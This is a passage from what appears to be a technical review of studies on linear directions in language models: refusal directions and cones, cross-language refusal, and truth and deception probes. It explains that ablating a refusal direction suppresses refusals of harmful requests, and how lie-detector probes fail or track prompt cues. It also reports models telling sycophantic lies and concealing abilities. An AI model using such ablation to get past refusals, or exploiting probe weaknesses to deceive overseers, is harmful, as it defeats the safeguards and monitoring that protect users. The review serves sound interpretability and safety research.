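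This appears to be a case of the same shape occurring in different subspaces, like the circle of seasons that reappears in a new plane. The evidence that the directions differ is stronger than the evidence that the shape is similar, because the interventions and the overlaps agree. The evidence for a similar shape is weakened by its baselines. The hierarchical points are averages over many examples that have passed through a low-rank map and been scaled to length one, whereas the researchers took the nouns directly from the model's activations. Averaging, projection and scaling all change the distances between points, and persistent homology is sensitive to those distances, so this difference in treatment could explain some of the gap between 1.88 and 4.87.

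A stricter baseline would assign the same names to random parents and repeat the procedure. If the resulting clouds were as close to each other as those of the real domains, the shared shape would be a product of the method. Persistent homology also ignores labels, so two clouds could have similar clusters at similar distances even if the clusters were arranged by level in only one of them. The claim that the common shape is a hierarchy therefore depends on the plots as well as the statistic.

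### Comparing shapes between models

Different models can share a shape but not a span, so *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 models from six families by shape alone. Its main measure, centred kernel alignment, scores how closely the similarities between all pairs of words in one model match those in another, ignoring rotation and scale. Because both models represent the same words, this comparison has the matching that Sakata and colleagues lacked. At corresponding depths, the score stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. Scrambling the contexts lowered the agreement substantially.

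Hu and colleagues also measured how context changes a concept's activation. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and in five others that directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt. If a context added the same vector to every word, the words would keep their arrangement. But the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance among displacements, and the researchers conclude that context moves each concept in its own way.

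Their other figures show more shared movement than this conclusion suggests. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38° to 50°, compared with nearly 90° for unrelated directions. Roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length therefore lies along a direction common to all the words. The principal components do not capture this because centring removes the average displacement. Each context seems to add a shift common to all the words, plus a part that depends on the word.

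The word-specific part has some regularity. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. This regularity also carries over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a held-out word would move in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging other words' displacements in that model, weighted by the similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B. After they removed the average displacement, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction, while predictions with shuffled weights scored near 0.

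To compare subspaces between models, Hu and colleagues computed principal angles in a space with one coordinate for each word, as Nava and Wyart did. A small angle means that two models divide the vocabulary in similar ways, but it does not identify the directions that encode the division. The agreement was closer for models that score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All these comparisons hold the prompt fixed and change the model. They make it plausible that models learn a common arrangement of concepts, but they do not show how much of that arrangement a single model preserves when the prompt changes.

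## Refusal: one direction, a cone, or a direction for each kind of request, 2024–2026

Chat models learn during training to refuse some requests, and researchers can count the refusals. This makes refusal easier to test by intervention than a hierarchy of categories. If refusal depends on a direction, changing the activations along it should change how often the model refuses.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They computed this direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The result shows that one direction is enough to control refusal on the prompts tested, but not whether other directions also control it or whether the direction is the same for other kinds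 of request.

### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They optimised vectors for their effect on the model's output instead of averaging activations. A vector counted as a refusal direction if adding it made refusal more likely and removing it made refusal less likely, with little change to the answers to harmless prompts. They then searched for regions in which every vector has this property.

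Each region is a cone, made up of all the non-negative combinations of N perpendicular vectors of length one:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

For N = 2 the cone is a quarter of a plane, with b₁ and b₂ as its edges. The definition excludes negative coefficients because a vector that strengthens refusal when added should weaken it when subtracted, so a mixture such as b₁ − b₂ might have no effect. Claiming that refusal occupies a cone is therefore weaker than claiming that it occupies a subspace. A five-dimensional cone contains 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the directions in its span.

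The researchers drew 256 random vectors from each cone and tested them by intervention. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but as they added dimensions, more of the sampled vectors had little effect, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four, and cones with more dimensions worked noticeably less well.

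A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if refusal depends on a single direction u. Suppose five mutually perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b₅ are at equal angles to u, so that u = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5. Each has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u. Any other unit vector in their cone is λ₁b₁ + … + λ₅b₅ with non-negative λs, and its cosine with u is (λ₁ + … + λ₅)/√5. This is at least 1/√5, because non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1 must themselves sum to at least 1. Adding any vector in the cone therefore pushes the activation along u.

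This explanation also predicts that the cone should weaken first at its edges, and more so with each added dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the edges tend to degrade first. But removing b₁ from an activation that lies along u takes away only a fifth of its component along u. That loss would have to be enough to change the model's answer, so strong effects at the edges of a wide cone would count against the explanation.

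The way the cones were built limits the conclusions that can be drawn from them. The optimisation forces the basis vectors to be perpendicular, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the model. The researchers also optimised all the vectors towards the same example responses, which they had produced by intervening on the difference in means. They acknowledge that these shared targets may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

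Some evidence suggests that the vectors in a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing the most effective of a few vectors for each prompt worked better than choosing the best of the same number of randomised runs with one direction. This advantage disappeared with many attempts.

Wollschläger and colleagues did not compare cones between layers or kinds of request, so these results do not show that the cone is shared between contexts. They could have fitted one cone to requests about fraud and another to requests about weapons, then measured the principal angles between their spans. The comparison would need a reliability ceiling, meaning the agreement between cones fitted repeatedly to the same prompts, because the optimisation starts from random vectors and may find a different cone each time.

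### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Two directions can be perpendicular and still belong to one mechanism. Removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers process the altered activation and may add less along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the difference in means and a refusal direction optimised to be perpendicular to it. Removing either one made later activations point less towards the other.

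The researchers proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer examined. They searched for directions that were nearly independent, in this sense, of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. They found several that still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last.

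In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had more effect than removing one, as we would expect if they act through partly separate mechanisms. Removing several differences in means, each taken from a different layer, had no more effect than removing one. The differences in means therefore seem to serve much the same function at different layers, though they could still point in different directions.

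These results are better evidence than the cone is for several mechanisms, because they rule out an effect that passes through the difference in means. But the difference in means is only an estimate of the direction the model uses. If the cosine between the two is 0.9, a vector perpendicular to the estimate can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.9²), about 0.44, with the true direction.

The control is also weak because Wollschläger and colleagues compared the optimised directions with random vectors, which are almost perpendicular to any given direction. A stronger control would use vectors optimised just as intensively for an unrelated change in the output.

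### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a user asks about an image without attaching it or asks what the model had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven categories from four datasets. Some involve harmful or sensitive content, others involve requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and one consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each category, the researchers took the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

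The table gives some of the cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, at layer 20.

| Categories compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
| Professional advice and indeterminate requests | 0.67 |
| Hate speech and requests that treat the model as a person | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
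| Harmless but alarming prompts and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Joad and colleagues also report a reliability ceiling, which most of the earlier studies lack. When they estimated a direction repeatedly from different samples of one category, the average cosine between the estimates was 0.96 to 0.99. The smallest categories have fewer than 50 prompts, so samples of 32 must overlap, which raises the ceiling somewhat. Even so, sampling noise can't explain cosines of 0.4 or 0.1. The directions fall into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't properly answer. The clusters don't simply follow the datasets, since CoCoNot's safety prompts group with safety prompts from other datasets.

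The usual random baseline is misleading here because ten of the eleven categories use the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations for two refusal categories and the benign prompts are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the benign average to the other two meet at 60° and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two categories have nothing in common. The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence of sharing, although they are more than twenty times the value for random directions. The cosines above 0.8 within the safety cluster are much better evidence.

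The steering results were more uniform. The researchers added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 prompts, half of which it had originally refused. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones. Results were similar in the other two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a smaller effect in Llama and essentially none in Qwen.

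Part of this agreement comes from the strength of the steering, since refusal rates can't differ much between directions once the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues still have good reason to describe the directions as versions of one control, because refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together whichever direction they used.

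The directions differed more clearly in the kinds of refusal they produced. When researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 refusals examined cited the model's own limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the request as unclear. Most of the safety directions produced objections about harm or ethics. In Llama and Qwen, the wording of the refusals matched the direction less closely.

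Removing directions revealed larger differences between the categories than adding them did. Most directions fitted to one category had little effect on refusals in general, while some fitted to other selections of prompts had a broad effect. Joad and colleagues attribute the broad effect to mixing prompts from all eleven categories and take it as evidence of a shared core. Their appendix makes this less certain, because the strongest results came from other selections, including one drawn from a single dataset. The choice of prompts used to estimate a direction seems to matter at least as much as the number of categories they cover.

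The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few of many thousands of features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. This suggests a large shared core, but few features are active at once, so lists this long may include many that hardly respond to either kind of prompt. Ties among these inactive features could put the same ones on every list.

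### Self-reference and the wording of refusals

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added a category of self-referential questions, which ask the model to reveal its instructions. They used support vector machines on Gemma-2-9B-IT to find one direction that separates harmful questions from ordinary ones and another that separates self-referential questions from ordinary ones. At layer 20, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. Khindkar and Povarova call the directions distinct but avoid calling them orthogonal.

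They fitted each direction to just ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many different boundaries would separate the classes perfectly, so the result depends heavily on the method. For harmful against ordinary questions, the support vector machine's direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference in means from the same prompts. A cosine of 0.252 between two categories is lower still, but the gap is much smaller when measured from 0.68 instead of 1.

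The interventions give better evidence that the directions do different things. Khindkar and Povarova added the difference in means for harmful questions while the model answered ten self-referential ones. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" in refusals of harmful questions from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. This supports the finding that refusal directions affect how a model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses.

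### One dimension or several

On the one-dimensional reading, all the directions share a component u that determines whether the model refuses, and their other components affect only the wording. Steering along any of them works if it is strong enough. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to u needs twice the strength that u does. Removing such a direction would usually do little, because it would take away only a quarter (0.5²) of an activation's component along u. A single shared component can therefore explain both why adding the directions has similar effects and why removing them transfers poorly.

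A model with several separate routes to refusal would produce the same pattern, because activating any one route would trigger a refusal, while blocking one would leave the others intact. The steering and removal results don't contradict each other, since steering tests whether a direction is sufficient for refusal and removal tests whether it is necessary.

The representationally independent directions favour several routes to refusal. Joad and colleagues also found that removing a direction derived from safety prompts affected safety refusals much more than refusals of impossible or unclear requests. This result supports several routes too, but less decisively than it seems to, because a model that says it can't see an image may simply be stating a fact, without using any refusal mechanism.

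One shared component is a good approximation for whether the model refuses harmful requests, but a less convincing one for refusals in general. A single dimension can't hold everything the directions convey about the kind of refusal. The number needed is unknown, because these studies compared individual directions from each category and did not estimate a subspace within each one.

### Detecting harm and refusing

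The model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so a direction fitted to the contrast between them could represent harm, refusal or both. Joad and colleagues separated the two concepts by comparing refused with answered prompts among harmful requests only, and then among benign requests only. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.28. Repeated estimates of the same direction agreed much better, at 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for benign ones.

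These two contrasts have no prompts in common, so the triangle argument doesn't apply, and 0.28 is well above the chance level of about 0.02. Refusal therefore seems to be partly shared between harmful and benign requests, but most of each direction is specific to its context. Even the shared part may reflect more than refusal, because the benign prompts that a model refuses tend to look harmful.

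The harm and refusal directions are more clearly separated in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) took a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the point where the model commits to an answer. Averaged across languages, the cosine between the two directions stayed between −0.10 and 0.10 at every layer. Some of this separation may come from taking the directions at different token positions.

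Despite the near-orthogonality, the harm direction influences refusal. Adding it throughout generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction. The model refused only 4% of benign requests. Adding the refusal direction did not reliably produce refusals.

### Across languages and input formats

In 2025 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages in which models refuse reliably, and that a direction from one such language also works in the others. Two studies from 2026 measured different things, and so seem to disagree about how far this extends.

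Kompella and Mahajan compared harm directions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 pairs of harmful and benign prompts translated into each language. At layer 11 of 19, the average cosine was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. This is strong evidence that the model represents harm in nearly the same direction in all six languages. However, the translated prompts share topics and sentence patterns, which may raise the cosines. The results concern how the model detects harm and don't show that refusal directions are also shared.

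Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, examined refusal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one. At layer 30, the layer used for the English direction, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, as expected for unrelated directions.

This doesn't show that Bashkir has a refusal direction of its own. The model answered 88% of the harmful Bashkir prompts before any intervention, so the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts involved few refusals. Interventions with the Bashkir direction also failed in Bashkir itself. The direction may therefore reflect noise, or differences between the two sets of prompts that are unrelated to refusal. Ivanova doesn't report a repeat estimate of the direction, which would help to settle this.

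Adding the English direction, however, cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in both languages through a direction found in English. This is evidence of a shared effect that the cosine at layer 30 does not show, since the direction computed from Bashkir prompts looks unrelated to the English one.

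Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared subspaces instead of single directions. They built a harm subspace of at most two dimensions for each of 18 languages from the weights of linear probes. For the languages with the least training data, the principal angles with the English subspace approached 90°. However, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu did little better than chance in late layers. A subspace built from probes that can't detect harm would be nearly orthogonal to the English one regardless of how the model represents harm.

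The format of the input seems to matter less than the language, at least for simple inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same requests as text, speech, images of the text and video of the text. The refusal directions for the three other formats had cosines of 0.896 to 0.974 with the direction for text. When they split a request between text and another format, the cosine fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the difference-in-means vectors shrank to between 45% and 72% of the length for text. The direction was thus largely shared, but the signal along it was weaker. The test covers only requests made of words, so it provides little evidence about harmful content in ordinary photographs or sounds.

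### What a comparison at one layer can miss

When Ivanova repeated the comparison at every layer, the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. This may be because the model reaches a common representation at different depths in different languages.

Suppose English prompts separate along u from layer 25 onwards, while Bashkir prompts separate along a perpendicular direction w until layer 35 and along u after that. The cosine between the two languages' directions would be 0 at layer 30 and 1 at layer 36, so a researcher who looked at only one of those layers would conclude that the languages share either nothing or everything.

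The choice of layer can also make sharing look more general than it is. Kompella and Mahajan report their high cosines at layer 11, where a probe could identify a prompt's language only 40% of the time, compared with more than 95% at layers 1 and 18. They also looked at the model's experts, specialised subnetworks that are each active for only some tokens. The sets of experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages overlapped most at layer 11, but at layer 18 they overlapped no more than expected by chance.

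The similarity between the directions for different kinds of request also depends on the layer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT, Khindkar and Povarova found that the cosine between the directions for harmful and self-referential questions rose from 0.28 at layer 12 to 0.39 at layer 20.

Because Ivanova searched every layer at five token positions, the peak needs a permutation test like the one Vicidomini used for truth. It would also help to compare each layer in one language with every layer in the other, since a direction may rotate with depth and same-layer comparisons would miss a match between different layers. If the late Bashkir direction were then similar across samples and affected refusals in Bashkir, a delay would be a better explanation than noise.

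## Truth probes that fail on other tasks, and the attempt to reconcile the results, 2025–2026

Most of the evidence for a shared truth subspace came from short statements researchers had written, such as "Paris is in France". A working lie detector would also have to handle a model's answers to arithmetic problems and its replies to users who want agreement. From 2025, researchers trained truth probes on one kind of task and tested them on others, and many failed. Some researchers concluded that each task has its own truth direction, but others replied that failed transfer can't support that conclusion.

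### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, examined whether a model's own answers are correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt is true. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven datasets: four of general questions (NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one of biology questions (BioASQ) and two of mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model judged each answer against a reference. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the token that ends the answer, then applied it to the other six datasets.

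Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all depend on recalling facts, worked on one another's questions. Most other pairs transferred poorly, and biology and mathematics were the most isolated. The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ but below 0.5 for most pairs. This similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer performance, which means it accounted for about 35% of the variation.

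Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. These were about as accurate as the ordinary probes, and for most pairs of tasks the coordinates they used overlapped by less than 15%. The low overlap is weak evidence of separate truth directions, because the penalty tends to keep only one of several coordinates that carry the same information. If coordinates 5 and 90 always rise and fall together, one probe may use only coordinate 5 and another only coordinate 90. The two probes then have no coordinates in common and a cosine of 0, but each answer gets the same score from both.

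Probes trained on six tasks were also much less accurate on the seventh, and a nonlinear probe did no better. To test more directly whether the six tasks' probe directions span the seventh's, the researchers fitted a probe to the seventh task's labels but allowed only combinations of the other six directions. It did worse than an unrestricted probe, so some of what identifies correct answers in each task lies outside the span of the other probes. This doesn't show that the directions are orthogonal, since the restriction would also reduce accuracy for a direction at 45° to that span.

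A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and about as well as the sum of their weight vectors. The sum's good performance does not confirm that the seven directions are orthogonal, because directions with positive cosines reinforce each other when added. If all seven probes were identical, their sum would be the same probe at seven times the length and would rank answers exactly as well. Azizian and colleagues argue that the result does confirm orthogonality, on the grounds that overlapping directions would interfere. Their conclusion that the geometries are "irreconcilable" also fits poorly with the success of one direction on all seven tasks.

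### What "orthogonal" means for trained probes

Azizian and colleagues count cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above chance for random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, and 32 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

Trained probes, however, should be compared with probes trained on shuffled or unrelated labels instead of random directions, because probes for unrelated labels may rely on the same few high-variance directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their activations, from a model with 8,192 dimensions, effectively vary in fewer than 100. If two unrelated probes pointed in random directions within the same 100-dimensional space, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.5 would be only five standard deviations above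 chance.

Trained probes can also look less similar than the concepts they detect. A probe's weights along directions where the activations barely vary have little effect on its scores, so the training data barely constrain them. Two probes trained on different halves of one dataset could therefore have a fairly low cosine similarity.

Even without noise, a probe's weights don't point from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones. Suppose that in two tasks the difference in means is e1 + e2, where e1 and e2 are perpendicular. Within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 1 along e1 and 10 along e2 in the first task, and 10 along e1 and 1 along e2 in the second. The best linear probe divides each component of the difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.01) in the first task and (0.01, 1) in the second. These probes have a cosine of 0.02, although truth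 shifts the activations in the same direction in both tasks.

### Harder tasks and added instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, returned to statements with known truth values and varied how many steps it takes to check them. Their factual tasks all concern the locations of cities and range from a plain statement to a count over several cities. Their arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25.

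A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and paired statements about cities, even though mathematics and geography were far apart in the study of the model's own answers. But in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as we would expect where the polarity-sensitive direction t_P outweighs the general direction t_G.

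Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in France had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes trained and tested on the same list length also did worse, starting with lists of three, where the model has to count rather than just check whether every city is in France. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

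Some of these failures may have little to do with sharing, because a probe can't find a truth value that the model hasn't computed. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could judge the statements correctly, and under one prompt even a probe trained on the three-step task reached only 0.59 on that task. The five-city task is better evidence, since a probe trained on it shows that the model does represent the information. But its statements are longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

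The researchers then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The cosine between probes trained with and without this instruction was mostly low, and close to zero for the simple factual tasks. Probes trained with differently worded instructions were much more similar to each other. Replacing the question with nonsense words, or with a request to read the sentence, also lowered the cosine, though by less. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the directions closely aligned with the original ones. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation at a later token, after the statement has ended, rather than from asking the model to judge the statement.

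The instructions had a clearer effect on transfer. Without them, the probe for two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts, but with them its mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The control prompts gave no such improvement. Perhaps the instructions make the model prepare the same kind of answer, such as "yes" or "no", for every task. The shared direction could then represent the answer the model is about to give instead of truth.

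### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between a wider range of domains, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They assembled true and false claims of five types:

- definitional, such as "a triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as an inference from "if A then B"
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
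- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong

They added three existing tests in which a model lies or conceals its abilities to achieve a goal, and two new datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science questions with no context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who states a preferred answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its earlier answer for the user's, and as honest if the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

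In the other new dataset, expectation-inverted, the researchers prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supply true and false statements as its replies. They label the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth also worked well on each other's data and on some of the older tests. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie, and probes trained on those lies didn't transfer back. When the researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each as the best individual probe. They concluded that some directions encode truth in every domain, some in a few and some in only one, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

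The expectation-inverted result depends heavily on the choice of labels. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, because the dataset labels true statements as lies. The probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which becomes 0.72 if its scores are reversed, so some truth information carries over with the opposite sign.

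von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, make the opposite choice. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and they count a false claim as a lie even when it fits the role. The two groups would label the same sentence differently, so a probe could pass one test because of the very property that makes it fail the other.

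### Why failed transfer leaves the question open

A probe uses the directions that best separate the classes in its training data, and other domains may not share those directions. Suppose g, a and b are perpendicular directions. In domain A, true and false statements average +1 and −1 along g, and +3 and −3 along a. Domain B is the same, but with a and b swapped. In each domain, activations within a class have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the two directions that separate true from false statements, and 3 along the other domain's direction, where the variation is unrelated to truth.

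The best probe for domain A is *g* + 3*a*, because *a* separates that domain's classes so well. In domain B, *a* contributes only noise, and the probe's AUROC is 0.56. Yet *g* alone has an AUROC of 0.998 in both domains. The optimal probe trained on both domains gives *g* about twelve times as much weight as *a* or *b*, because each of those is unreliable in half the data.

Failed transfer therefore shows that one domain's probe isn't enough for another, but not whether some other direction would work for both. Azizian and colleagues go further by searching within the span of the other tasks' probes, but even this can miss g. If every probe in the span has a large component that is noise in the new domain, there may be no combination of probes that removes all the noise.

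A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 on a new task has failed to transfer, but unlike a probe near 0.5, it still separates the classes, in reverse order. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on instructed lies, role-played deception and answers that contradict a model's beliefs, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradict beliefs. Kumar attributes the failed transfers to different kinds of deception occupying disjoint regions, and controlling for the choice of layer didn't improve transfer. But reversing that probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.853, so the two domains share a direction that separates the classes. The probe may be tracking something whose relation to deception differs between the datasets.

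Kumar's probe for instructed lies seems to detect something other than lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite instructions to lie. The probe separated these from honest examples as well as it separated actual lies. It could be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the wording of the instructions.

Successful transfer can be misleading in the same way. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect AUROC for probes tested on lies about subjects absent from their training data, but notes that the probes may have learned the structure of the prompt template, which was the same across subjects.

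To test for such cues, von Klinski and colleagues built datasets in which truth conflicts with other properties. In one, the prompt is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" follows it but is wrong. In other datasets, truth conflicts with how likely the model was to give an answer or with the private belief of a character it was playing. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. Compliance with instructions could also explain some of the transfer failures in Ying and colleagues' study, since a true statement complies when the user asks for a fact but not when the user asks for a dishonest speaker.

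### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions with an extension of iterative nullspace projection, the repeated removal of probe directions described earlier for gender. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Run nullspace projection on all domains together. This yields several perpendicular directions that work across domains. The researchers also remove directions that only some of the domains share.
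2. Take the remaining activations and run the same procedure separately in each domain.

The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. The second-stage directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others. Their accuracy in their own domain is good evidence that each domain has truth-related information that the removed directions don't contain. Their poor transfer is less informative, because the first stage had already removed most of what transfers. As with gender, the number of directions found this way doesn't reliably indicate the rank of the subspace.

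To look for directions shared by some domains but not others, the researchers used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a label with two values, a single step is enough:

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

δ is the difference between the two class means, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and μ is their mean. The fraction measures how far h lies towards one class, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. Afterwards the two classes have the same mean, so a linear probe can't learn to tell them apart.

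When Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth, new probes for it performed at chance, while probes for the other types kept almost perfect scores in their own domains. After the erasure, transfer between those other types worked for only some pairs. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the domains share partly overlapping sets of directions. In a numerical model they fitted to the results, most of the sharing came from subspaces common to three to six domains.

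The LEACE erasure results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which each domain has only one truth direction. Suppose three domains have the truth directions 0.8e + 0.6x, 0.8e + 0.6x and 0.8e + 0.6y, where e, x and y are perpendicular unit vectors. Every pair has a cosine of at least 0.64, so transfer may work between all three domains. Erasing e leaves 0.6x, 0.6x and 0.6y, so the first two domains still transfer to each other, but neither transfers to the third. Partial overlap between domains is well supported, but the LEACE results don't show that any single domain has several truth directions.

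### Post-training and steering

Ying and colleagues next compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. The direction for sycophancy was also less similar to the directions for the other types in the chat models. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly.

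The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison can't show which change came first or whether one caused the other. It does show that the overlap between two contexts can change during training, so a concept subspace estimated in a base model may not cover the same contexts in the chat version.

They also tested whether the directions affect answers. They steered Llama-8B along each direction as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05, so neither kind of direction had much effect.

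The test also favoured directions from factual domains, because all the questions were factual. Ying and colleagues offer this explanation. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The result shows that a direction can be good for detecting truth but useless for steering a particular task. A fair test of the general direction would measure its effect in several domains, including sycophancy.

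### A cosine weighted by the data

The ordinary cosine between the probes of Ying and colleagues was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A is the probe under test, w_B is a probe trained on the target domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. If the activations varied equally in all directions, this would be the ordinary cosine.

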